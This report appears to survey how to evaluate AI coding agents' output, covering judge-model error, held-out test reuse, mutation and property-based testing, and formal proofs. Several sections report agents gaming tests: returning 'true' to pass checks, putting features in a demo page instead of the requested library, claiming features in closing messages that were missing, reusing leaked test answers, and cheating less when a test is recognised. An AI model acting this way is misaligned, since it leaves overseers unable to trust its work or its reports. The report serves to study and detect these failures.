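Take an invented judge that accepts 80% of bad runs and rejects 2% of good ones, and suppose it reports 94%. Then 0.94 = 0.98s + 0.8(1 − s), which gives s = 0.14 ÷ 0.18, or about 78%. In 1,000 runs:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would satisfy the user | 762 | 16 | 778 |
| Would not satisfy the user | 178 | 44 | 222 |
| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

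The team can investigate the 60 rejected runs, but the 178 bad runs that the judge accepted look just like successes. This judge would still give a score of 80% to software that never satisfied anyone.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) works through the same correction, which comes from a 1978 statistical method for imperfect tests. People label a sample of runs as good or bad, and the team compares those labels with the judge's to estimate *a* and *b*, then solves for *s*. The observed score is too high when the true rate is below a ÷ (a + b) and too low when it is above. For the invented judge the crossing point is 97.6%, so that judge scores nearly all software too high. A stricter judge could score very good software too low.

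The correction is also unstable in this example, where the divisor is only 0.18. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this happens when the judge barely separates good runs from bad, because the divisor is then close to zero. The observed 94% corresponds to a true rate of 83% if the judge accepts 75% of bad runs, but only 50% if it accepts 90%. Even if people labeled 100 good runs and 100 bad ones, Lee and colleagues' formula would put the uncertainty in the true rate at about 15 percentage points either way, however many scenarios the team ran. At that point the money is better spent on a stricter judge.

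*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) suggests that a judge could realistically miss 80% of failures. The study tested an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Simulated customers talked to the agent, an automatic check that included a model judge assessed the conversations, and people then read them all. In one batch, the check caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that people found. In another, it passed all 100 conversations, but people confirmed 23 defects in them. One simulated customer remembered a dairy allergy when dairy was already in the cart, then told the agent to confirm the order anyway. A judge has to connect the allergy with the earlier dairy order to see the danger.

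The model had often flagged problems, writing 125 notes about suspected bugs in a set of 220 conversations. But its scoring form had only three categories, so it filed 113 of the 114 notes about carts and order confirmations under "brand voice". The final verdict didn't use the form, and a conversation failed only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. So *a* has to cover everything between the run and the verdict, including the form and the code that reads it. Two out of nine is a tiny sample, and it counts kinds of problem rather than runs. It makes 80% believable for a badly built check, but doesn't show that 80% is typical.

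Scoring each scenario separately also helps when the judge is lenient, provided its mistakes are random. The scenario that always fails would then score about 80% and the sound ones about 98%, and the gap would be clear after enough runs. If the judge always overlooks that kind of failure, more runs won't reveal it.

Even a careful judge would miss some misunderstandings. A commenter in *Building Attractor* imagined a shop that has to block a feature in certain countries. The coding agent writes a program that trusts a country label sent with each request. The testing agent reads the documentation, sends requests with different labels and finds that the program blocks the right ones. But a customer in a blocked country could get the feature by changing the label. The other side thought a testing agent would notice this flaw, but neither side tried it.

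### How a hidden test wears out

A held-out test is one that the agent cannot see or edit while it writes the code. The term comes from machine learning, where researchers test a model on data they kept out of its training. Holding a scenario out stops the agent from weakening it or writing code that handles the tested cases and little else. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents had to build or improve other agents, one result scored 100 on the cases its builder could see and 28.3 on the held-out ones. In many of the runs, the researchers found code written for particular visible cases. A gap in scores alone doesn't prove that an agent fitted its work to the test, because hidden cases can be harder than visible ones, as *OWE-Bench* notes.

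This protection weakens each time somebody reports a result back to the agent. Suppose the shop keeps the lamp scenario hidden and an agent delivers program A. Somebody then reports to the agent that the program refused a customer who bought at 10:00 on 1 June and asked at 15:00 on 1 July. The agent could correctly switch to calendar days. It could also raise the limit from 30 periods of 24 hours to 31, and the lamp scenario would still pass. But the new program would then give a refund to someone who bought at 23:00 on 1 June and asked at 22:00 on 2 July, a day too late. The scenario exposed the first bug, but it can't distinguish the right repair from the wrong one and the agent now knows what is in it, so somebody has to write a new scenario.

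Reporting only "passed" or "failed" reveals less, but the information still accumulates over many rounds because the agent keeps whatever changes raise the score. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes the same problem in statistics, where analysts who keep adjusting their work to one held-out set easily end up fitting that set. It also offers a remedy that provably prevents this for a large number of checks, using differential privacy to limit how much an answer reveals about any one item in the data. It is unclear how well this would work with a few dozen scenarios and an agent that needs to know what went wrong.

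Most teams will need something simpler. They could use one set of scenarios for daily feedback and another for the release decision, replacing any scenario in the second set once an agent has seen its result. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar split. Agents repeatedly revised a program that processed recordings of Quran recitation, trying to improve a single score. In the first experiment, the failure reports included the expected answers. In the second, the researchers removed the answers, gave the agents 151 recordings and withheld another 107, on which they ran the final program themselves.

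StrongDM's scenarios seem to have both guided the agents and judged the finished software. Willison describes agents constantly running them against the software while other agents built it, and McCarthy says that the work continues until it converges. Neither mentions a separate set saved for the end. If there was none, a high satisfaction score showed that the agents had learned to satisfy those scenarios, which is useful to know but is weaker evidence about tasks nobody wrote down. *Instant Software Factories* (2026) argues that this is why a software factory is harder to judge than to assemble. The tasks and tests in an ordinary benchmark stay fixed, whereas a factory's agents can change the product, the list of work and the process that evaluates them.

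### What outsiders have seen

The public evidence consists of one visit and two releases, and neither McCarthy nor Willison reports a satisfaction score, a count of defects that reached customers, or a comparison with software that people had reviewed.

Willison visited with a small group of invited guests in October 2025, when the team was three months old and already had its own coding agent, the copied services and a swarm of simulated testers working. He was impressed, especially by the copies, but surprised because security software was the last thing he expected anyone to build from unreviewed code. He objected mainly to the cost. McCarthy had written that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on language models had room for improvement. Willison put that at $20,000 a month per engineer and said the method would interest him far less at that price. The blog jmason.ie (2026)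 shared his doubts about cost and also questioned the code's quality, again because this was a security product.

In February 2026 the team released Attractor, the coding agent at the centre of its factory, as three specification documents with no code at all. One commenter in *Building Attractor* had Claude build it in a night and got a working agent, which then made a better toy weather app than Claude had made alone. The team also released CXDB, a store for agents' conversation histories, with about 32,000 lines of code. Another commenter read parts of it for a few minutes and listed what looked wrong:

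- The program chose what to do after an error by searching the text of its own error messages, so a reworded message could change its behaviour.
- It ignored many errors without reporting them.
- One block of code ran to 800 lines.
- It copied text needlessly in several places.

Somebody else had noticed that the installation notes referred to a download that did not exist.

The commenter admitted they didn't know the program well enough to call any of this a definite bug, and the 800 lines would be a problem only for people who intend to read them. The ignored errors are more serious. A scenario would catch them only if it made those errors happen, but a programmer saw them within minutes. A scenario that started with a new user following the instructions, however, would have found the missing download. One of CXDB's developers thanked the commenter, promised to set agents to work on the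 list, and said that human experts can still generally beat the models.

Some readers suspected that the whole publication was marketing. A member of the team answered that StrongDM had agreed to a sale the month before. On 5 March, Ordman (2026) announced in *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization* that the security company Delinea had completed the purchase. The announcement covers StrongDM's access controls but does not mention the factory.

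Two weeks later, Yubico (2026), a maker of physical security keys, presented a joint product with Delinea for companies that run software factories. A particular person must use a key to approve an agent's work before it goes live, or any other action with serious consequences before it happens, but need not have read the code. McCarthy has since started a company called Diffusion, which builds software factories for "high-consequence settings", according to his speaker profile on the conference site Sched. Diffusion promises large companies "clear ownership" and risk controls along with the agents.

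## Do agents pass the tests without delivering what was asked?

An agent can pass every test and still deliver the wrong thing, in three different ways. Suppose the online shop asks for a refund module that both its website and its call centre can use.

The test may be wrong. If its author miscounted and expects the shop to refuse a refund for the lamp on 1 July, a program has to get the refund rule wrong to pass.

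An agent may exploit a flaw in the test. StrongDM's agents passed a test that checked too little by writing a function that always returned "true". An agent that finds the expected answers and copies them is also exploiting a flaw.

An agent may also pass a sound test but neglect the rest of the request. For example, it might write the refund rule into the web page that the tests check, where the rule works but the call centre can't use it.

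A team can correct a wrong test or close a flaw, but neither fix helps against neglect, because there is nothing in the test to repair.

### Rebuilding a data table

*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026), a paper by three Microsoft researchers, describes an experiment that isolates neglect. The researchers asked agents to rebuild a data table, a grid on a web page with rows that users can select and sort and columns they can resize. Microsoft uses the original, written for the web toolkit React, in products such as Teams. The agents had to produce an equivalent for another toolkit, Angular, and deliver it as a library, which is code that other programs can import and reuse. The instructions asked for "standalone, reusable building blocks" and ruled out a single large demonstration.

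The original program served as the specification, and the agents could read its source code. Whatever the original did counted as correct, which avoided the kind of ambiguity found in "within 30 days".

A table library displays nothing on its own, so the 222 tests opened a demonstration page that was supposed to use it. They clicked, typed and dragged in a browser to check that the page behaved like the original. The original passed all 222 tests, so a correct library could too.

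The agents were GitHub's Copilot command-line tool running Claude Opus 4.7 and the same tool running GPT-5.5. Each did the task nine times, three times under each of these conditions:

- The agent had no access to the tests and decided for itself when it had finished.
- The agent could run the tests as often as it liked, but saw only each test's name and whether it passed. Its instructions called the tests "a development aid, not as the goal".
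- The agent had the same access without that warning. Its instructions told it to stop once the tests passed and it had covered what the task required.

The researchers then examined four parts of each library: selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation.

| Agent | Test results | Tests passed, of 222 | Runs with a part unused or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | unavailable | 177, 165, 189 | 0 of 3 |
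| Claude Opus 4.7 | available, with warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | available, no warning | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | unavailable | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | available, with warning | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | available, no warning | 222, 221, 221 | 3 of 3 |

Without test results, the agents wrote real but incomplete libraries. They checked their work with their own unit tests, which did not cover much of what happens when a person clicks and drags. One agent considered trying the table in a browser, decided its unit tests were enough, and missed 33 of the 222 behaviours.

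With results available, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222. But in seven of the 12, at least one of the four parts worked only because the agent had written it into the demonstration page. This was true of 20 of the 48 parts across all the runs. For 12 of those 20, the library contained its own version, which the page never called. For the other eight, the library had no working version. One GPT run produced no library, just a single file of 1,758 lines, yet the agent's closing message listed sorting, selection and resizing among the things it had built. A manager who read that message alongside a score of 221 would have had no reason to look further.

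### Switching off the library

To prove that a part of the library was unused, the researchers emptied the function that did its work and ran the tests again. In simplified form, the change looked like this:

```typescript
// As delivered
setColumnWidth(column, width) {
  this.widths[column] = Math.max(this.minWidth, width);
}

// Disabled
setColumnWidth(column, width) {
  return;
}
```

One Claude run and one GPT run had passed all 222 tests, including the 29 that concern resizing. With the library's resizing function disabled, Claude's version passed only 17 of the 29, because its page relied on the library. GPT's version still passed all 29, because its page resized the columns with a separate copy of the code. The researchers repeated this for all 12 unused parts, and no test result changed. As a control, they disabled three parts that the pages did use, and some tests failed each time.

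Hiding the source code of the tests did not prevent any of this. It stops an agent from tailoring its code to the details of a check, but for the results to be useful, a test name such as "sort arrow moves to clicked column" still has to identify the missing behaviour. That test checks only whether the arrow moves. It passes whether the code that moves the arrow is in the library or in the page, so the results don't show the agent that the code belongs in the library. One GPT agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", meaning the test tool.

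GPT's libraries had detached or missing parts in five of its six runs with results available, with or without the warning. Claude's had the problem in two of six, both without the warning. In GPT's remaining run, it never ran the tests and finished in about nine minutes with a genuine library that passed 161 of them, much like the runs without access. Claude's four sound libraries were still less finished than the three it wrote without results. Those three all included the file needed to publish the library and Claude's own unit tests, but none of the four had either.

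Eighteen runs of one task can show that this happens but not how often, and newer models have since replaced both models tested. The warning seemed to make a difference for Claude, but with three runs per condition that could easily be luck, and the two sets of instructions also differed in other ways.

The demonstration page is a bigger difficulty. The agents that used the tests had to build one, because the tests needed a page to open. The agents without access delivered none, so the researchers wrote pages for them that called the library. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of seeing results from the effect of having to build a page where the library's code could end up. Ma and colleagues reply that programmers normally develop such a library through a demonstration page, as Microsoft does with the original. That makes the failure more relevant to real projects, but the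 comparison is still less clear-cut than it looks from the counts of none of six and seven of 12.

### Wrong tests and nearly empty ones

Ma and colleagues could trust their tests because the original program passed them all, but most teams have less reason to trust theirs. Ma and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2026), who audited 168 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models) and found critical problems in 25.7% of what they examined.

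Fawcett (2026) gives examples in *Rebuild Dossier* of how an agent responds to a faulty test. His tool records how an existing web application behaves, turns the recording into a specification and tests, and hands these to an agent that never sees the original. One test typed into a form before the page had finished loading its interactive code, so the text disappeared. No ordinary user would type that early, but the agent bypassed the toolkit's normal input handling to make the test pass.

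In another application, a number on the page counted upwards after the page opened. The tool took a screenshot mid-count, when the number was "104+", and the agent put "104+" on the page as permanent text instead of writing a counter. Both mistakes came from capturing a page at the wrong moment, so Fawcett warns that they may be the same problem.

The emptiest result came from a to-do list app written by an outside developer. The only test of its page checked that three phrases appeared. The agent built a page with those phrases but no way to add a task, although it also wrote server functions for creating, changing and deleting tasks. The original app passes the test too, so the test was not wrong. This was neglect, as in the Microsoft experiment, but the test checked far less. The agent is also harder to blame here, because it had little other information about what the page should do.

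Fawcett also found that one test leaked its answer. He had withheld this test from the agents' normal work and told them to run it once, at the end. In two of the nine usable runs, the agent obeyed and failed. In the other seven, it ran the test at least five times and passed. The specification didn't include the exact wording the page needed, but the test's failure message did. Passing a test that reveals its answer doesn't show that an agent worked the answer out, though the agents may not have set out to cheat, since reading a failure message and fixing the program is ordinary debugging.

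When Fawcett added the missing text to the specification, all eight usable runs passed. In an October 2026 correction, he noted that the agents still ran the withheld test two to five times, so they no longer needed the leaked test but could still use it. He has also withdrawn several larger claims about the tool, including that it mechanically enforced its building rules. His cases are useful as individual observations, but they don't show how often such things happen.

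### How often do current models exploit tests?

Researchers measured this several times in late 2026. Their figures range from well under 1% to more than half, largely because they counted different things.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave nine models 20 tasks from large open-source projects, three times each, after removing the answers from the environment. Nearly every model looked for an existing solution at least once instead of working one out. They did this mostly on the harder tasks, and no model did it on two of the 20. Claude Opus 4.8 was flagged only once, for something Gui considers normal engineering for that task. He tested no GPT models. He chose tasks hard enough to provoke the behaviour, so his results are weak evidence about everyday work. Gui thinks the models learned the habit in training environments where the answers leaked.

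Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports on model behavior during training, when a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. Mythos 5.1 earned a reward by cheating in about 0.06% of coding attempts, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. Mythos 5.1 and the most recent of the earlier models tried to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task in roughly 20% to 28% of attempts, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate. Its final report clearly contradicted what it had done in 0.18% of attempts.

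Few attempts at such shortcuts succeeded, partly because Anthropic had closed off its coding environments well. More could succeed at a company whose tests are easier to cheat. But when Anthropic audited the environments in which models learn to operate a computer's screen, it found that about half rewarded such shortcuts or made them possible, and it temporarily withdrew those.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2, the newest model, cheated in about 10% of runs on a benchmark built around tempting shortcuts, against about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best. But in one of the benchmark's environments, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7% when a line in the prompt mentioned that this was a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple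 of days and calls it very tentative.

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, tests will understate how often it misbehaves in ordinary use. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a sense of being tested appeared to influence one of the model's choices. Anthropic gave little indication of how large the influence was, or whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

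Telling a model not to exploit the tests helps somewhat. On impossible coding problems, Claude Mythos Preview exploited the tests in 37.5% of cases, and in 20.0% when the prompt discouraged it, according to *Section 4a*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic system card.

### Checking more than the score

The most direct defence against neglect is to check the form of the deliverable as well as its behaviour. Ma and colleagues wrote a program that counts the places where the demonstration page calls each part of the library and flags any part that is never called. Disabling functions is a stronger check, because a page could call the library without using the result. It takes little computer time. The whole suite of 222 tests took 52 seconds in one run. Most of the effort is human, because somebody has to decide in advance what form the deliverable must take and then find the right functions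 in a project whose layout the agent chose.

A team can also write its own small program that uses the library, and test that instead of the agent's page. For the refund module, the program could stand in for the call centre. Ma and colleagues had to write one for each of the six runs without access to the tests. These programs were between 1,240 and 3,392 lines long, partly because the agents had designed their libraries differently. Correcting a mistake in one program lowered that run's score from 170 to 148, so the team also needs to check its program for errors. If the specification fixes how other programs will call the library, one program can test every attempt, but the team then has to make more decisions before work starts.

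Varying the tests works best against copied answers. If the counter's final number had changed between tests, a fixed "104+" would have failed. But variation would not have exposed the unused libraries if every test still visited the agent's own page. Each new test also needs a correct answer to check against. A team rebuilding an existing program can get one by running the original, but a team building something new has to work it out and could get it wrong.

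Withholding test results until the end keeps the agent from working towards the score, and it saves time. Claude took 17 to 27 minutes without results. With them, it took between 65 minutes and nearly four hours and ran the tests 35 to 114 times. But withholding results also makes the product worse, with 33 to 74 of the tested behaviours missing. It is also unfair unless the specification contains everything that the tests check. Fawcett's two agents that followed their instructions failed because they had not been given a text they needed.

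Ma and colleagues suggest several compromises, all untried: limiting how often the agent may run the tests, reporting only how many passed, checking the form of the deliverable before any test runs, or giving a single verdict at the end. Checking the form first looks the most promising because it targets neglect directly and keeps the feedback that took nearly every run past 220.

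## How can one tell whether a test suite is strong enough to replace reading?

A team that stops reading code relies on its tests to expose mistakes, so it needs to know which mistakes they would miss. Coverage is the easiest measure to obtain, but also the weakest. A formal proof is the strongest, though it can still miss some mistakes.

### What coverage counts

Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. Branch coverage is the share of the possible outcomes of its decisions, such as the "yes" and "no" of each "if", that occur during the tests. Suppose the online shop has settled on calendar days, and an agent writes the refund rule like this:

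```python
def decide(days):
    if days <= 30:
        return "refund"
    return "refuse"
```

One test checks that a request on day 10 gets a refund, and another checks that a request on day 40 does not. Together they run every line and both branches, so coverage is 100%. If somebody later changes `<=` to `<`, the shop will refuse refunds on day 30, but both tests will still pass with 100% coverage. A third test at day 30 would catch the error without increasing coverage.

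Coverage also counts code that a test runs without checking the result. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026) describes a dashboard whose tests an agent wrote with little oversight. One file had no unit tests but reached 100% statement coverage because a large acceptance test happened to run its functions, and 13 deliberate changes to the file did not make any test fail. According to Salesforce's *Maintaining Code Quality at Agent Speed*, an agent that has to raise coverage adds assertions that run lines of code without testing the logic.

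Low coverage is still a useful warning, because tests can't find a mistake in a line they never run, but high coverage is weak evidence that a suite is strong. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) analyzes more than 100,000 tests that 11 models wrote for 318 Java methods. Among tests by the same model, coverage had almost no relation to how well the tests detected deliberate changes to the code, with correlations mostly below 0.2. Between the models' averages, the correlation rose to as much as 0.82. Coverage might therefore help a team choose a model, but it is a poor guide to the strength of a particular suite. The models date from 2025, but coverage measures the same thing when newer models write the tests.

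The CRAP metric combines coverage with cyclomatic complexity, the count of separate paths through a function. The letters stand for Change Risk Analysis and Predictions, and a high score marks a function that is both complicated and poorly tested:

CRAP = complexity² × (1 − coverage)³ + complexity

For a function of complexity 10:

| Coverage | Calculation | CRAP |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 × 1 + 10 | 110 |
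| 50% | 100 × 0.125 + 10 | 22.5 |
| 100% | 100 × 0 + 10 | 10 |

Even with full coverage, a function's score can't fall below its complexity, so a strict limit forces the agent to simplify the function. But the metric has the same weakness as coverage, and an agent can lower the score without testing anything. If the agent splits the untested function, which scores 110, into two functions of complexity 5 and 6, they score only 30 and 42.

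### Breaking the code on purpose

Mutation testing measures whether the tests would detect a mistake, by making mistakes deliberately:

1. A tool runs the tests on the unchanged program, and they must all pass.
2. It makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, such as `<=` turned into `<` or a plus sign into a minus. These copies are called mutants.
3. It runs the tests on each mutant. If any test fails, the tests have "killed" that mutant. Otherwise it has survived.
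4. Somebody sets aside the equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original, so that no test could kill them.
5. The mutation score is the number of killed mutants divided by the number of non-equivalent ones.

If a tool makes 200 mutants, of which 10 are equivalent and the tests kill 152, the score is 152 ÷ 190, or 80%. Each of the 38 survivors is a change to the program that no test catches. The refund tests at days 10 and 40 would miss the `<` mutant, but the test at day 30 would kill it.

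No tool can recognise every equivalent mutant, so somebody has to identify the rest or accept a score that is slightly too low. Suppose the shop refunds the lower of the price paid and today's price, and the code picks the price paid if it is less than today's. Changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" only affects which price the code picks when the two are equal, so the refund is the same.

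Mutation testing is also slow. The Microsoft researchers' suite of 222 tests took 52 seconds, so running it on 200 mutants would take almost three hours. Tools save time by running only the tests that reach the mutated line, or by mutating only recently changed code. The developer in *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* started such partial runs by hand instead of running them continuously, and had an agent sort through the surviving mutants.

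No score makes reading unnecessary, and the list of surviving mutants is more useful than the percentage. A suite could reach 100% while the program lacks something the shop needs. If nobody wrote code to refund postage, the mutation tool has no postage code to change. Mutation testing also uses the program's current behaviour as the standard. Suppose an agent reads program A, which counts 24-hour periods, and writes tests that expect it to refuse the lamp on 1 July. Those tests could kill every mutant while enforcing the wrong policy.

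### Rules for every input

Each refund test so far checks the result for one known input against one known answer. A property-based test states a property that should hold for every valid input, and a tool generates inputs to look for one that violates it. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* that such a test needs a property, a generator of valid inputs and an oracle, which decides whether a result is right.

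One property for the shop is that two customers who buy on the same date and ask on the same date get the same answer. Program A violates it, because at 15:00 on 1 July it refuses a customer who bought at 10:00 on 1 June but accepts one who bought at 16:00 on 1 June. The test only compares the two answers, so nobody needs to work out in advance which is correct.

The generator matters as much as the property. If the tool picks request dates at random from the year after the purchase, a case reveals the fault only when the request falls on day 30, at a time between the two purchase times. That happens about once in 1,100 cases, so a run of 100 cases would find the fault less than one time in ten. If the tool picks only from days 28 to 32, a run of 100 will almost certainly find it.

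Agents are good enough at this to find bugs that people had missed. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had an agent read Python packages, infer properties from the code and documentation, and test them. On review, 56% of its bug reports were valid, as were 86% of the 21 that the researchers ranked highest. Naziri and colleagues later filed 180 reports on ten larger programs, including databases and compilers. Of these, 44 duplicated other people's reports. Maintainers confirmed 65 of the rest and had fixed 23. For *PBT-Bench* (2026), researchers planted bugs in 40 Python libraries, choosing ones that the libraries' own tests missed, and the best agent found 83% of them.

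These results are good evidence that agents can look for bugs, but the agents had documentation to work from. An agent that takes "30 days" to mean 30 periods of 24 hours has no reason to think of the same-date property.

### Proof, and what it proves

Generated tests can miss an important case, however many there are, but a formal proof covers every valid input. Someone writes the requirement as a statement in logic, and a program such as Dafny or Lean checks a proof that the code satisfies it. The proof doesn't show whether that statement describes what people wanted.

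*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step exceeds a given length. Its formal specification required only that the answer be zero or more, so Dafny still accepts the program if someone replaces the whole calculation with `result := 0`. For a ladder whose only rung is 463 units up, with steps of at most 1, the original returns 462 and the replacement returns 0.

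The researchers found this by applying mutation testing to specifications. Their tool changes a program, keeps the versions that Dafny still accepts, and searches for an input on which their answers differ from the original's. They showed that 3,323 of 3,910 specifications from two benchmarks allowed more than one answer. Among the single-function specifications that one benchmark had labelled "strong", 70.2% were weak.

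Benchmark exercises are a poor guide to how carefully engineers specify critical software. A specification can also reasonably leave some freedom, since a route planner may return any of several equally short routes. Even a specification that allows only one answer can be wrong. For example, one that required 30 periods of 24 hours would be strong by this definition but would wrongly refuse the lamp.

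The same danger appeared in one of the largest proof projects that agents have completed. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program specifies. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that one expert directing many agents moved its core from one proof language to another in about six weeks, closing all 4,908 proof obligations. Before most of the proof work began, an audit found that the agents had translated 1,091 theorem statements as "True". A proof checker will always accept a proof of "True", and the project had built without errors. Other agents caught the mistakes by comparing the translation with the original, so the project still depended on reading the theorem statements, though not the code.

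Once the statements were sound, the proof was very valuable. GPT-6 Astra spent 24 hours improving the new compiler, and the test programs it compiled ran in 11.7% less time than those compiled by the original CompCert. The correctness theorem still held, so nobody had to read the agent's changes to know that they preserved the meaning of a C program. This is about the strongest case for conformance, but it depends on C already having a precisely defined meaning, which the phrase "within 30 days" does not have.

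Agents can also write a program and its proof together. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave agents 43 projects based on real software, with formal specifications already written. The best agent, running GPT-5.5, finished 27 projects within 90 minutes each and proved 87.3% of the individual specifications. Stronger models have appeared since. In five cases, an agent replaced a hard-to-prove algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one. The slower programs still met the specifications, which did not cover speed.

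### Martin's line of six agents

Martin combines most of these checks. His system, published as *SwarmForge* under the account name unclebob, passes each piece of work along a line of agents. The demonstration by Clean Coders sets out what each one does:

| Agent | Work | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Specifier | Turns the request into Gherkin acceptance tests and a procedure for checking the user interface by hand | The tests and the procedure |
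| Coder | Writes the program, its unit tests and the code that runs the acceptance tests | A program that passes the acceptance tests |
| Cleaner | Rewrites code and tests until they meet limits on duplication and CRAP | Tidier code and tests |
| Architect | Improves the modules and their dependencies, and adds property-based tests | Restructured code with broader tests |
| Hardener | Runs mutation tests on the code and on the Gherkin scenarios | Code with a stronger test suite |
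| QA | Turns the specifier's procedure into scripts that operate the user interface, and runs them | A notice that the work is complete |

Each agent works in its own copy of the project and passes on a saved version of the code with almost no commentary. For small tasks, Martin offers a version with only a coder and a cleaner, and no Gherkin tests. Goldsmith reports that six agents working in sequence worked well for him, but six working in parallel produced "very bad results", including duplicated functions and badly designed interfaces.

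Two of the six agents mainly enforce rules about code structure. For example, the cleaner can't pass the code on until it is free of excessive duplication and complexity. Mutating the Gherkin scenarios helps catch tests with empty step definitions. If the tool changes "the shop refunds $40" to "$41" and the test still passes, the test was not checking the amount.

The line of agents is weakest at its start, because the specifier writes both the acceptance tests and the procedure that QA later carries out. If it misreads "within 30 days", the coder will build the wrong rule, the hardener will make sure the tests enforce it, and QA will confirm that it works on the screen. The best protection is for a person to read the specifier's scenarios before the coder begins, and the four-agent version has the specifier ask for approval at that point.

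### How good are the tests that agents write?

Agents find it easier to build a program than to test one. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave agents detailed specifications of 165 command-line programs and asked for complete test suites. Ordinary mutation tools apply fixed rules, such as turning `<=` into `<`, but each mutant in this benchmark breaks one stated requirement. That partly removes the blind spot for missing features, because a suite that ignores a requirement will not catch the mutant that breaks it.

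Tests written by Claude Opus 5 killed 55.5% of the mutants and those by GPT-6 Astra killed 50.1%, while the other four models stayed below 40%. About 95% of the two leaders' tests were valid, meaning the correct program passed them. Programs that the same agents wrote from the specifications passed about 92% of the reference tests. A team could easily mistake a long list of valid, passing tests for a strong suite.

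The agents tended to test each feature in its simplest form. In one program, a search command had to accept several files, and the mutant ignored all but the first. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with a single file and missed the fault. Another mutant produced a script for the wrong command shell. Opus requested the right script but checked only that the result was long and mentioned some commands, so it also missed the fault.

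These scores aren't comparable with an ordinary mutation score of 80%, because the researchers chose faults that were hard for tests to catch. For 73% of the mutants, only one reference test detected the fault. On the other hand, the specifications were far better than those most projects have. When GPT-5.6 Sol had the official documentation of 30 programs instead, its score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%.

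Two large studies looked at tests that agents had written in real projects. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 for the use of mocks, which are stand-ins for parts of a system that are slow or awkward to use in a test. For example, a test of the refund code might use a mock payment service that always replies "refunded". This makes the test fast and repeatable, but the test will keep passing if the real service changes its replies. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others.

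That comparison pools projects of very different kinds, which can mislead, as *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) shows. The study covers 114,134 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared project, in 391 Java projects. About 60% of requests changed tests, whether or not an agent took part. But within the same project, and for changes of the same size, the odds of changing tests were 1.65 times higher when an agent took part. Some of the gap in mocks could also reflect which projects use agents, since that gap shrank to 36% against 28% in projects where agents were more active.

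Milanese and colleagues found no difference between agents and people working alone in how well their tests covered the changed code. But agents added new tests more often, and changed or deleted old ones less often. This could become a problem as software ages. Suppose the shop extends its limit from 30 days to 60. The old test that expects a refusal on day 40 will fail, and an agent will correct it. The tests at days 10 and 30 will still pass, so nothing prompts the agent to add one at day 60. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark by Shang and colleagues (2026) in which agents did worst on tests like these, which still passed but didn't check the new behaviour.

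Agents do better when they audit a suite that already exists. AtCoder, a programming contest site, accepts a program if it passes a set of hidden tests. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave an agent only the problem statement and one correct solution and had it write difficult tests. These tests exposed bugs in 589 of 20,375 accepted programs, and five agents together exposed bugs in 906.

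The researchers took the expected answer from eight accepted solutions rather than from the agents' judgement, and used a slow but simple program to settle disagreements. Another program checked that each input obeyed the rules of the problem, and the researchers discarded 1,094 programs that had failed only on inputs the rules forbade. Among programs that AtCoder had rejected, the agents' tests caught 92% to 93% of the faulty ones and the official tests caught 93.6%, so the agents' tests work best as an addition to the official ones. However, contest problems are short and exact, and few companies have eight correct versions of a refund program to compare.

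### When code and tests share a mistake

Tests are most convincing when they come from a different source than the code. If one agent misreads the shop's refund rule and then writes both the code and the tests, the tests will pass even though the code is wrong. None of the scores above can detect this problem, which *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) calls a common-mode failure, the engineering term for safeguards that fail together because they share a cause.

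Tests written from existing code are especially likely to miss its faults. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites an experiment in which models' tests detected 25% of faults, but only about 14% when the models had written them from the faulty code. Mutation testing doesn't help here, as Zhao and colleagues point out, because it requires every test to pass at the start, which excludes any test that exposes a bug in the current program.

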